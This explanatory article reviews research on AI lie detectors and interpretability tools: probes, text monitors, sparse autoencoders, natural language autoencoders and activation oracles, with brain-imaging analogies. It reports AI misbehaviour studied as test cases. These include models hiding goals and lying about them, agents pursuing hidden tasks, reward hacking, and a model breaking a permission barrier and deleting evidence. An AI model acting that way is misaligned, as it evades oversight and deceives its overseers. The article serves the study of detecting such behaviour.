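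Hollinsworth and colleagues don't think this proves the detector is broken, because many of the spontaneous lies were subtle or hardly lies at all. In the shelter case, the model wrote that it was meeting 82 percent of its commitments, then wrote that the last delivery was 40 percent short. A person might call that reply muddled rather than deceptive.

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, got better results with Llama-3.1-70B. Probes trained on instructed lies reached a balanced accuracy of 0.89 on spontaneous lies, compared with 0.93 for probes trained on spontaneous lies. The probes trained on spontaneous lies scored 0.98 on instructed ones. But when the task was to tell inventions from omissions, the probes trained on instructed lies correctly identified only 16 percent of spontaneous inventions and 39 percent of spontaneous omissions.

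The two studies used different scenarios and thresholds, so Luikham's spontaneous lies may simply have been more blatant. Together, the studies suggest that instructed and spontaneous lies have something in common inside a model, but that a detection rate measured on instructed lies is a poor guide to the rate for spontaneous ones. Where researchers can collect spontaneous lies, they should train and test their detectors on those.

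Instructed lies also pose a problem in models because a prompt to say something false may change what the model treats as true. A volunteer who denies holding the five of clubs still knows that it is in their pocket.

### Which replies are really deceptive?

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that this uncertainty about labels is the main obstacle to progress. They focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a system tries to make someone believe something false in order to achieve a goal. They think researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception or honesty, for three reasons.

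The first is that a deceptive act may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned only that whining gets the door opened, and have no idea what its owner believes. Likewise, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be responding to the name without trying to mislead her.

The second difficulty is role play. One test from the MASK benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the US president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but it wrote the scene like a novel, beginning "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight". MASK would count this as dishonest, though a novelist who writes dialogue for a liar isn't deceiving readers. When researchers asked Gemini who would be likely to write such prompts, it often suggested an AI safety researcher.

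A probe's reading can also change with the role a model plays. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. In that role, the models accepted 41 to 89 percent of the period's false beliefs, compared with 3 to 6 percent normally, and the truth probes' readings also moved towards "true". Removing the directions the probes used reduced the effect by at most 13 percent, so the scholar's answers mostly depended on something else.

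Third, a prompt may change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. In the MASK scenarios, by contrast, a request to stop role-playing was almost always enough to change the answer. Smith and colleagues think Gemini may have believed it was Qwen, in which case "I am Qwen" was a mistake and not a lie.

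Liars' Bench shows how this affects published results. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), which uses the benchmark, counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. Another part of the benchmark pressures models to answer dangerous science questions wrongly. Smith and colleagues tried an early version on Google's Gemma, which often gave a wrong answer and then said it had done so deliberately. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the current version, and it disagreed with 34 percent of the "lie" labels and 13 percent of the "honest" ones. Some of those disagreements may be the checker's mistakes, but a detector can't score well against labels that are often wrong.

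Smith and colleagues considered several ways round the problem, including reading the model's written reasoning and training a known belief into it. The AI Security Institute's model organisms combine the two. But researchers can include a lie in a test only if they already have some way to catch it, so the tests leave out lies that no method can detect, which may be the ones that matter most. Smith and colleagues claim only that nobody can yet show that a detector works on strategic deception, not that detectors will fail on it.

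### Testing for known falsehoods

Another workaround is to ignore intent and look only for statements that the model believes are false. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Telling FIBS*, a study from the research organisation FAR.AI. They collected 163,016 transcripts in which a reader can usually tell from the text whether the assistant believes what it says. In some, for instance, the assistant misreports a result that appeared earlier in the conversation. They then trained larger probes that combine activations from six layers and many tokens.

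The most striking test used two model organisms with different hidden goals. Both used the same words to deny having a particular goal, but only one was lying. The probe flagged 94 percent of the false denials and 3 percent of the honest ones.

This is much better than any result in the AI Security Institute's tests, and Hollinsworth and colleagues write that their probes also work in the institute's setting. The two findings are compatible, because the institute used probes that read a single layer and had suggested that combining layers might help. A hidden goal might also stand out only because the model was trained on it, as a memorised banknote stood out to volunteers in a scanner. But in many of its tests, FAR.AI's team compares a probe's scores for "Yes" and "No" answers to the same question, which should cancel much of that effect.

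The training transcripts are mostly artificial, and FAR.AI has since released *SynthDeception* (2026), a set of more realistic scenarios for testing such probes. Even a perfect falsehood detector would miss some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some open models could reliably mislead people without stating anything false.

### How many flags would be right?

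Suppose a company runs Apollo's probe on a million conversations, of which 100 are deceptive. At the corrected detection rate of 73.2 percent, the probe flags about 73 of the 100. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest conversations, so only about one in 138 flagged conversations is deceptive.

The table repeats the calculation with other published figures. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on AI agents that use software tools.

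| Probe | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, as first reported | 96% | 1% | 96 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| Apollo, corrected | 73.2% | 1% | 73 | 9,999 | 0.7% |
| FAR.AI, hidden goals | 94% | 3% | 94 | 29,997 | 0.3% |
| AgentDecept, false statements | 56.8% | 2% | 57 | 19,998 | 0.3% |

The false alarm rate matters far more here than the detection rate. Apollo's probe would need to flag no more than about one honest conversation in 14,000 for half its flags to be right. The AgentDecept probe caught only 18.9 percent of the deceptive cases when its threshold was tightened to a 1 percent false alarm rate, even though its AUROC is 0.979, where 1 is perfect. Its false alarm rate is also per turn. If errors on different turns were independent, an honest ten-turn conversation would have an 18 percent chance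 of at least one false alarm at the 2 percent setting.

False alarms can also become much more common when a detector is used on unfamiliar material. Hollinsworth and colleagues, in a study of preference learning, trained a detector on one set of conversations and used it on another. With the threshold set to catch 99 percent of lies, it flagged roughly half of a small Llama model's honest replies.

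A flag that is usually wrong may still help in deciding what to check next. Apollo's probe would narrow a million conversations to about 10,000, and deceptive ones would be roughly 70 times more common in that group. If a second test caught 90 percent of lies, had a 1 percent false alarm rate and made errors independently of the first, about 40 percent of the conversations flagged by both would be deceptive. Two probes on the same model may well make the same errors, so the second test should use a different kind of evidence. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026), which proposes another detector, likewise recommends using it as one signal in an audit, alongside other checks.

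### Could a monitor just read the text?

An alternative to a probe is a text monitor, a second AI model that reads the conversation. FAR.AI compared the two on agents instructed to carry out a hidden task alongside their official one. After each action, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the two possible answers. In one set of scenarios, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7 percent and the best text monitor 97.7 percent. In another, the figures were 98.0 and 97.6 percent.

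These monitors could see the agent's actions but not its written reasoning. The main comparison also left out some strong commercial models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, because they refused too many requests. Probes therefore have at most a small lead in accuracy. They have a clearer advantage in price, because the text monitors cost orders of magnitude more to run.

Probes have a harder time outperforming a monitor that can read the model's reasoning. In Cooney and colleagues' tests on model organisms, such a monitor had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.65 for the best probe. The comparison favours the monitor, because the researchers used the models' written reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs and discarded replies whose reasoning showed no clear sign of them. On Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning before it answers, the monitor scored 0.53 on prompted lies,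 while Apollo's probe scored 0.84. Text monitors are therefore a good choice while models reason openly. Probes may be more useful when models don't, or when the lie depends on something that never appears in the conversation, such as a hidden goal.

Google already uses probes on its Gemini models for an easier task than detecting lies, which is spotting requests for help with cyberattacks. The evidence is in the user's own words, so nobody needs to know what the model believes. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for catching models that cheat to earn a reward during training, and reports a clear internal signal that accompanies the cheating. A reliable signal would be enough to catch the cheating, but it wouldn't show that the models "know" they are cheating.

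## Do the tools find thoughts that are not there?

A lie detector raises a false alarm when it flags an honest reply. An interpretability tool can also make a more basic mistake by reporting a belief or an emotion in a system that has none. Researchers can test for this by running the tool on something that certainly lacks what the tool is meant to detect. Brain researchers did this in 2009 by scanning a dead fish, and AI researchers now do it with untrained networks.

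### The dead salmon

Craig Bennett and three colleagues put a dead Atlantic salmon in an fMRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. According to Stanford Law School's *What a dead salmon reminds us about fMRI analysis* (2009), its task was to judge "what emotion the individual in the photo must have been experiencing". Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People* reports that the team had bought it dead at a market about an hour before the scan.

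The team analysed the salmon's scans as they would a human volunteer's, testing each voxel separately. They reported "several active voxels" in a cluster inside the fish's brain cavity, according to Discover.

The number of tests explains the result. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, point out that a typical fMRI scan has 130,000 voxels. If each test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false positive, noise alone will produce about 130 "active" voxels, and a scan with none is practically impossible. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the error rate that researchers will accept for the whole scan by the number of tests:

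0.05 / 130,000 ≈ 0.0000004

A voxel counts as active only if noise would produce such a strong signal less often than a set threshold. Bennett's team reanalysed the salmon data with a statistical check for chance findings, and Science News' *Trawling the brain* reports that no active regions remained.

Bennett told Live Science that he wanted to persuade "the minority of researchers who report uncorrected statistics" to correct them. He objected to this careless habit, not to fMRI itself. The study later won an Ig Nobel Prize, which honors research that makes people laugh and then think. Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how researchers think about corrections, and perhaps what they publish.

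### Other false findings in brain imaging

Correcting for the number of voxels doesn't prevent every false finding. In 2009 Edward Vul and colleagues looked at 55 papers that linked brain activity to personality or emotion, often with correlations above 0.8. More than half of the researchers they surveyed had first selected the voxels whose correlation passed a threshold, then reported the average correlation in those same voxels. This is circular. In a study of 16 people, a voxel passes a 1 in 1,000 threshold only if its correlation is at least 0.74, so the average of the voxels that pass must also be at least 0.74, even if brain activity has nothing to do with personality. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the voxels with one set of data and measuring the correlation with another.

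The software could also produce false findings. Anders Eklund and colleagues (2016) took scans of people who were resting and analysed them as if they came from experiments, so any effect they found was false. About 5 percent of the analyses should have found an effect, but up to 70 percent did with some common settings for judging clusters of voxels.

Even sound software leaves researchers many choices. In a 2020 study by Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues, 70 teams tested the same nine hypotheses on one fMRI dataset. No two teams analysed the data in the same way, and they often disagreed about whether the data supported a hypothesis.

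In 2017, Poldrack, Vul, Yarkoni and seven others published recommendations for making brain imaging more reproducible. They and other reformers asked researchers to scan more people, share their data and code, and register their analysis plans before seeing the results. These reforms make it more likely that a coloured patch reflects a real difference in the signal, but they don't establish what the difference means. Lindstrom's inference from insula activity to love would have been just as weak with perfect statistics.

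### Sentiment in an untrained network

Before training, a language model has its structure, but its weights are random numbers and it has learned nothing about language. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) used such a model as the equivalent of the dead salmon in the brain-scan study. They took BERT, an early language model from Google, replaced its weights with random numbers, and gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. Then they looked in its activations for signs of whether each review was positive or negative.

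The tools found thoughts that were not there in two ways. Several of the main patterns in the activations correlated with sentiment at the usual 5 percent threshold, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance. Like Bennett's team at first, the team deliberately did not correct for the number of correlations it tested, and it expected the correlations to disappear after a correction.

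The probe's success is harder to dismiss than the salmon's active voxels, which were noise, because the random BERT's activations contain information about the reviews. A random network can't understand a review, but it gives each word an arbitrary list of numbers, and the same word always starts with the same list. A probe can learn which numbers go with "terrible" and which go with "wonderful". It would be a mistake to conclude that BERT had worked out the sentiment, because the probe learned it from the labels.

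Méloux and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a trained network with randomised copies of itself, not just with guessing. Their test works as follows:

1. Apply the tool to the trained network and record its score *T*, such as a probe's accuracy.
2. Randomise the network's weights, apply the tool again from the beginning, and record the new score.
3. Repeat the second step *B* times and count the randomised networks that score at least *T*. Call this number *k*.
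4. Calculate *p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1).

With 100 randomised networks, the trained one passes at the 5 percent level only if no more than four of them match its score. The team tried the test on three kinds of probe:

| What the probe predicts | Trained model | Compared with guessing | Compared with randomised networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | Every layer is much better | No layer is distinguishable |
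| Parts of speech | BERT | Every layer is better | Only the middle layers are better, by a smaller margin |
| Locations of places | Pythia-160M | Every layer is better | The final layers are better |

Despite the result in the first row, the trained BERT may have learned something about sentiment. Its advantage over the random copies grew in later layers, and a larger experiment might detect it. For parts of speech, Méloux and colleagues note that much of the information is already in the individual words and remains after passing through random layers. Only what the trained network adds to this should be attributed to training. In the location test, they kept the trained word embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for each token at the start) and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in the places' coordinates. Random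 layers reduced this to about 38 percent, and the trained layers accounted for clearly more than the random ones.

This control catches a mistake that the random-label check from Barez and colleagues misses. The probe on the random BERT would pass that check, because the real labels correlate with differences in wording. A truth probe that had learned to detect rare cities would pass it too. Running that probe on a randomised network would expose the problem, since a network with no information about geography shouldn't help anyone tell true statements about capitals from false ones.

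### Sparse autoencoders and random models

Other researchers had already found similar failures. The oldest example in the survey by Méloux and colleagues comes from image recognition, where tools highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led a network to its answer. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's weights and found that some of the highlighted pictures still looked sensible. The survey lists similar results for probes, sparse autoencoders and methods that intervene on the network.

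In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of the same models. They sampled 100 features from each SAE. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote a description of each feature based on passages that activated it. They then gave Llama new passages with some words marked, and it had to judge from the description alone whether the marked words activated the feature. Researchers often use scores from tests like this to argue that an SAE has found meaningful features.

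In many settings, SAEs on the random models scored about as well as SAEs on the trained ones. In a control that gave each word different random numbers every time it appeared, scores were close to chance. This suggests that the descriptions succeeded on random models because those models still treat each word consistently.

The features themselves were different. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using its entropy:

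*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on token *i*. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and entropy rises as the activity spreads over more tokens. In the trained models, entropy increased in later layers, as expected if features there respond to ideas that can be worded in many ways. In the random models, it was usually lower and didn't increase in the same way. A feature labeled "false statement" might therefore score well because it responds to the word "false", and a random network can also have features that respond to single words.

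Some comparisons have come out differently. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2023 that such scores did distinguish trained one-layer models from random ones. Heap and colleagues also saw relatively low scores for their smallest random models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Another team found that SAEs extracted much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap's team replied that chess positions may lack the sparse, word-like structure of language. They also stressed that their result concerns the scores and doesn't show that SAEs on trained models find nothing the models have learned.

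A follow-up made the SAE random instead of the model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed parts of an SAE at random values, or kept them close to random values, and trained the rest on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. On the usual tests, the partly random SAEs did nearly as well as ordinary ones:

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Partly random SAE |
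|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Matching single features to known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model's answers | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In one version of the partly random SAEs, training could change each feature's direction as long as its cosine similarity to the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. Up to 36 percent of the direction's squared length could then come from training, which leaves room to learn something useful. But the ordinary SAEs had no such limit and gained little from the extra freedom on these tests.

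Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen, so they knew which features an SAE should find. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, almost all of them common ones, and the best design recovered 43 percent. An SAE could therefore miss a rare state, such as an intention to deceive, and still explain most of the variance.

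### Several explanations for the same data

Comparing results with those from a randomised network rules out only one alternative explanation. Méloux and colleagues think the deeper problem is that several explanations can fit the same observations equally well, which statisticians call non-identifiability.

They illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input, 0 or 1, into two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher might try to explain the output by finding a set of units that can produce it without the others. A alone works perfectly, and so do B alone and the two together. More observations of the same kind will never distinguish between these explanations, and choosing the simplest still leaves a tie between A and B. The researcher needs a different experiment, such as forcing A to 1 when the input is 0. The output then becomes 1, which the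 "B alone" explanation does not predict.

It is easy to see which intervention to try in this example, but usually not in a large model. Causal methods have produced convincing explanations of random networks too. Méloux and colleagues therefore want researchers to report every explanation that survives their tests, with a measure of uncertainty, instead of presenting one as the answer.

The team accepts that a network may really run one particular algorithm, even if many explanations fit the data, but argues that researchers still need evidence that singles out that algorithm. The team also responds to the objection that better tools will solve the problem without any general theory of statistics. It points out that many of the improvements so far, such as simpler probes and random baselines, are themselves statistical controls that researchers adopted one case at a time.

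The demand would be too strict for a tool that only suggests what to investigate next, and the team exempts exploratory work. An NLA led Anthropic to the mistranslated training examples behind Claude's foreign-language replies. Those examples were the evidence, so the NLA's text didn't have to be the only possible reading of the activations. A company that reports a model's belief based on the text alone has no such independent evidence.

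### Teaching an NLA to start with falsehoods

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) face the same problem. If very different texts allow equally good reconstructions, a good score can't show that one of them describes what the model was thinking. For *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), two outside researchers, Zhang and Turner, tested how much the text depends on the warm start, the training stage in which an NLA learns to imitate Claude's guesses about a model's thoughts. They changed those guesses and kept the rest of the training the same.

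They used Anthropic's published code on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with 20,000 documents instead of 100,000. Their normal NLA explained 70 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with the 75 percent Anthropic reached with more data.

The first experiment added a line from the Roman senator Cato, "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", to every guess. After the warm start, the NLA reliably ended its explanations this way. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely in fewer than 100 steps, about 12 percent of that stage. The explanations were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that never changes uses up space without helping to rebuild a particular activation.

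Next, Zhang and Turner asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into the guesses so that it would be hard to remove. One guess compared the momentum of a list to "Carthage's legendary merchant networks". The share of explanations that mentioned Carthage was 9 percent after 100 training steps and 0.6 percent after 200. At the end, two in 1,000 mentioned it, neither with affection. So training can remove an irrelevant opinion that came from the warm start, which counts in the method's favour.

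The third experiment had a much worse result. Zhang and Turner asked Claude for guesses that were related to each passage but completely false. For an advertisement about Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft began in Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. They trained one NLA on such guesses and compared it with the normal one. To score the NLAs' explanations of 1,000 passages not used in training, they had Claude Opus 4.8 split the explanations into separate claims and check each claim against the passage.

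| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started with falsehoods almost caught up with the normal NLA in reconstruction, measured by variance explained, though 99.3 percent of its claims were still implausible. The normal NLA's results are also worrying, since nobody had sabotaged it and reinforcement learning still reduced its share of plausible claims by almost two-thirds while improving its reconstructions.

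Zhang and Turner suggest two ways in which false text could carry so much information. A few true details may carry most of it. Even when Claude was supposed to write only falsehoods, it usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly. The last paragraph of an explanation describes that word and matters most for reconstruction. An NLA whose warm start contained only that paragraph reached 0.67. The falsehoods may also, or instead, follow a pattern that the reconstructor can learn, as in the earlier example of the Korean king.

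The experiment has important limits. Qwen2.5-7B is small and fairly old, and the training set was also small. When Anthropic tested its NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, 64 percent of claims about a passage's theme were true, compared with 28 percent of claims about names and 24 percent of claims about other details. That NLA was more truthful than either of Zhang and Turner's, although it explained less of the variance (0.61). Zhang and Turner chose the word "plausible" because they could check claims only against the passage. Nobody knows exactly what Qwen was computing, so a claim that is false about the passage could still be true about the model. That seems unlikely for most of the claims, because they described the text and not the model's opinion of it.

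### Identifying an activation without describing it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that the reconstruction score for natural language autoencoders (NLAs) tests whether a text is sufficient to identify an activation, not whether the text is true. Similarly, "the man drinking gin" can direct someone to the right guest at a party even if his glass contains water. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also describes reconstructions that depend on an explanation's wording even though its content is false.

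Slava Chalnev, who developed a similar method independently of Anthropic, noticed this early. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, the text from his tool was enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time. He took the result mostly as confirmation "that the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good".

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured both properties in the four NLAs that Anthropic has released for open models. A judging model that saw only an explanation could answer questions about the original passage, such as its topic or language, with 79 to 86 percent accuracy. It could also pick the passage's true continuation from ten options at least 96 percent of the time. Yet between 76 and 93 percent of the explanations'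 claims were unsupported by the passage or contradicted it. For example, one passage gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly indicated that the passage was about someone's real name, but gave the names "Kristopher Ellis" and "Scott Gellell".

When Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs on three open models, false claims and badly written text increased as reconstruction improved. Zhang and Turner's normal NLA also became less truthful during training, but Anthropic found that the rate of false claims in its own NLAs stayed roughly flat. The difference might come from the size of the models, the data or how each team counted claims.

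### Can better training reduce the false claims?

Lek and colleagues propose a new reward. In the original method, the reconstructor makes a single best guess at the activation. Their method, Flow-NLA, learns the range of activations compatible with an explanation by using the explanation to remove noise from activations. The reward can then credit an explanation for ruling out possibilities even if it doesn't change the best guess. On all three models, this kept most of the gain in useful information, and false claims increased less than under the old reward. The team acknowledges that the new reward may still favor unsupported wording, because it doesn't check whether claims are true.

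Anthropic has not answered Zhang and Turner directly, but a paper from its fellowship programme addresses the same weakness. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B and used a judging model to reward true claims and penalise false ones during the last 50 steps. The share of true claims rose substantially, with little harm to most other results. When they used the same reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and hedged, because a vague claim is harder to get wrong.

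The judge could still check only claims about the passage, so an NLA might learn to stop inventing names but keep inventing motives. Anthropic's auditors rely on statements about motives. Bazzani and Mossing report that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview broke through a permission barrier and removed the evidence. They also report that the NLA's text described the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection. The cleanup is in the record of the model's actions, but the motive is an interpretation that a verbalizer that started as a copy of a language model could probably have supplied from the story alone.

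Bazzani and Mossing therefore built tests whose answers are not simply facts about the passage. In one, they marked the correct option in 30 multiple-choice questions and a wrong option in a 31st, then gave them to Qwen in that order. If Qwen answered the last question wrong, they removed the mark and asked again to see whether the mark had influenced it. A judge had to determine from the NLA's text whether the mark had influenced Qwen. Performance improved early in training, but neither further training nor the team's other changes to the method raised it. They suspect that the activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

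Their tests of hidden knowledge were more encouraging. They asked Qwen when a piece of prose was written, how old a blogger was, and what an essay writer's native language was. For almost every wording of the questions, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA explanations than from the text itself. The explanations evidently made information available that Qwen didn't report when asked. This is better evidence than a reconstruction score, because the researchers knew the right answers and compared the tool with reading the text. They also found that some abilities got worse after the first 100 steps of training even as reconstruction kept improving, so the NLA with the best reconstruction isn't necessarily the best one for an audit.

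### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them, such as "Is the model hiding something?" Adam Karvonen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. Unlike an NLA, an oracle learns from questions with known answers, and much of its training is predicting the words just before or after an activation.

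*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists the problems that Arya Jakkli, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda had found with these tools. The oracles often gave false answers, or answers too vague to be wrong. In one set of tests on reasoning problems, a judging model classed 49 percent of the answers as vague or generic. When Jakkli's team asked an oracle what number a model was about to give as the answer to an arithmetic problem, "10" and "12" came up for every problem, whether the right answer was 138 or −8,369.

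The oracles were also hard to evaluate because an oracle can reconstruct the words near an activation and answer from those, as any reader of the text could. Both teams call this text inversion. If the text mentions modular arithmetic and the oracle reports that the model is unsure about it, the oracle may have recovered the topic and guessed the uncertainty.

To test whether the oracle was reading Qwen 3 32B's internal state or only its text, Jakkli's team gave Qwen pairs of problems, one complete and one missing a necessary fact. They took activations from phrases that appeared in Qwen's reasoning about both, such as "No, because it's a". Because the words were identical, any difference in the oracle's answers would have to come from Qwen's internal state. The oracle gave the same classification for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. It never correctly identified the missing fact, and it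 reported missing information 59 percent of the time when nothing was missing.

Another of their experiments resembles scanning a dead fish, because part of it gave the tool nothing to read. Some Chinese models contain information about politically sensitive events but refuse to discuss them or give false accounts. Jakkli's team asked oracles what such a model was withholding, with and without the model's activations. On some topics, the oracles revealed *more* censored information without the activations. Each oracle had begun as a copy of the censored model, so it already contained the information, and its new training had apparently weakened the censorship. An investigator who saw only the results with activations might have believed that the oracle was reading the information from them.

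Some results were positive. When the team pushed a model slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected this before another model could detect any change in the text. Jakkli's team had found that an oracle was poor at detecting when a model was agreeing with a user just to please them, but Bauer and colleagues attribute such results largely to the oracle's habit of answering "No". On their own version of the task, its answers were right only half the time, but the relative probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" had an AUROC of 0.83. The habit can't be the whole explanation, because Jakkli's team had used the same kind of measure and got 0.60. However, Jakkli's team had tested only 20 prompts, on a different model, so neither figure shows how well oracles do this in general.

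Bauer and colleagues raised an oracle's average score on their benchmark from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance, by using better training questions and activations from several layers. They report that it still frequently makes things up. One of their remedies is to ask the same question ten times and keep an answer only if at least eight of the replies agree. In a test where a model was hiding a secret word, single replies were right 47 percent of the time, and answers that passed this filter were right 94 percent of the time, but the filter discarded about four in five cases. It also works only if an oracle's mistakes vary from one reply to the next, so an oracle that answers "10" to every sum would pass it.

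## What would show that a model believes or intends something?

Many of the difficulties with brain scans arise because the brain is hard to access, whereas researchers can easily examine a language model's internals and run experiments on it that no neuroscientist could run on a person. But they still need to know what would count as a belief or intention, and that is often harder to establish for a model than for a person.

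### Where the comparison with brain scanning fails

The clearest difference is that a scanner gives a blurred and delayed signal, while a researcher can copy every number a model computes. Researchers can also start again, because, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, a model begins each new conversation in the same state, with no memory of earlier prompts. Lorne Semrau, by contrast, had already heard similar questions and complained of tiredness when Cephos scanned him a third time. With a model, researchers can repeat a conversation with only one word changed, so any difference in the activations comes from that word.

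Researchers can also edit what they find inside a model. Dehaene and colleagues write that exchanging one conscious content for another "remains a dream for neuroscientists". Studies of patients with brain damage, such as the follow-up to the Coke and Pepsi study, offer a similar kind of evidence, but researchers can't choose where the damage occurs. Researchers can also build a model with a hidden goal and check whether a tool detects it. The nearest equivalent in lie-detection research was telling a volunteer to lie about a playing card.

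Other differences make models harder to study. Brain researchers can begin with states that people recognise in themselves, such as pain or fear, but models don't share our evolutionary history, and researchers have no agreed list of the states they might have. Economists can also pay people to reveal how confident they are, whereas a model can't collect the money and might not want it. Under one scheme that Herrmann and Levinstein describe, a person who announces a probability *x* receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − *x*² if it is false. Someone who thinks rain is 70 percent likely maximises their expected payment by saying 0.7.

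Models also change between versions, so a tool that researchers have validated on one version needs testing again on the next. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares a Claude model before and after the training that turned it from a text predictor into an assistant. Both versions read a message from someone whose pain had gone after taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose. Partway through the message, the J-lens listed "unsafe" and "dangerous" for the assistant, but "pain", "now" and "feels" for the earlier version.

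Finally, training can change a tool's readings. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections whenever someone interrupted its work to ask for them. They then gave it transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug, and asked for a progress report without any interruption. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more common on the J-lens's lists. Removing the directions for these words raised the score to 0.22, so in this case the readings and the behaviour had changed together. If a developer instead rewarded a model for producing reassuring lists, the model might learn to change the lists and keep the behaviour. Brain-scan lie detection doesn't carry this risk, because suspects can use countermeasures but nobody can adjust their neurons to produce a particular scan.

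### What an intervention adds to decoding

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes two principles that most theories of mental content rely on. Under the information principle, a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with. Under the use principle, what a state represents depends on its later effects. A probe provides evidence only of correlation, while an intervention provides evidence of a state's effects. The decoder's dictum mistakenly treated correlation as enough to show what a state represents.

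Chalmers gives the example of a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play the board game Othello. Probes could read the position from its activations, including whether the square e4 held a black tile. The team then changed the activations to represent a white tile on e4, and the network chose moves that suited the altered board. If the network had not been using this information itself, its moves should have stayed the same.

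Another example shows that an edit can work without revealing a belief. Researchers altered a model called GPT-J so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The altered model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, which suggests that the edit did more than change one word. But the model did not name the Eiffel Tower when completing "Rome has a tower called". A person who believed that the tower was in Rome could normally complete both sentences.

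### Effects that the intervention creates

One common intervention copies part of an activation from one run of a model into another. Suppose *v* is a direction of length 1, and *p*(A) and *p*(B) measure how far the activations in runs A and B point along it. To copy that part of A into B, researchers calculate

*h*(new) = *h*(B) + (*p*(A) − *p*(B)) *v*

If B's output then changes to match A's, it is natural to conclude that the model stores the relevant information along *v*. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show with a tiny network why this can be wrong. For an input *x*, its three internal units hold the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is

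0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3 = *x*

Normally, only unit 3 determines the output. Unit 1 copies the input but has no effect on the output, and unit 2 could affect the output but is always zero. Suppose we copy activity from a run with input 5 into a run with input 3, but only along the direction that points equally towards units 1 and 2. The units change from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, as it would be for input 5. The intervention succeeds without changing unit 3, because the difference in unit 1 between the two runs activates unit 2, a dormant pathway.

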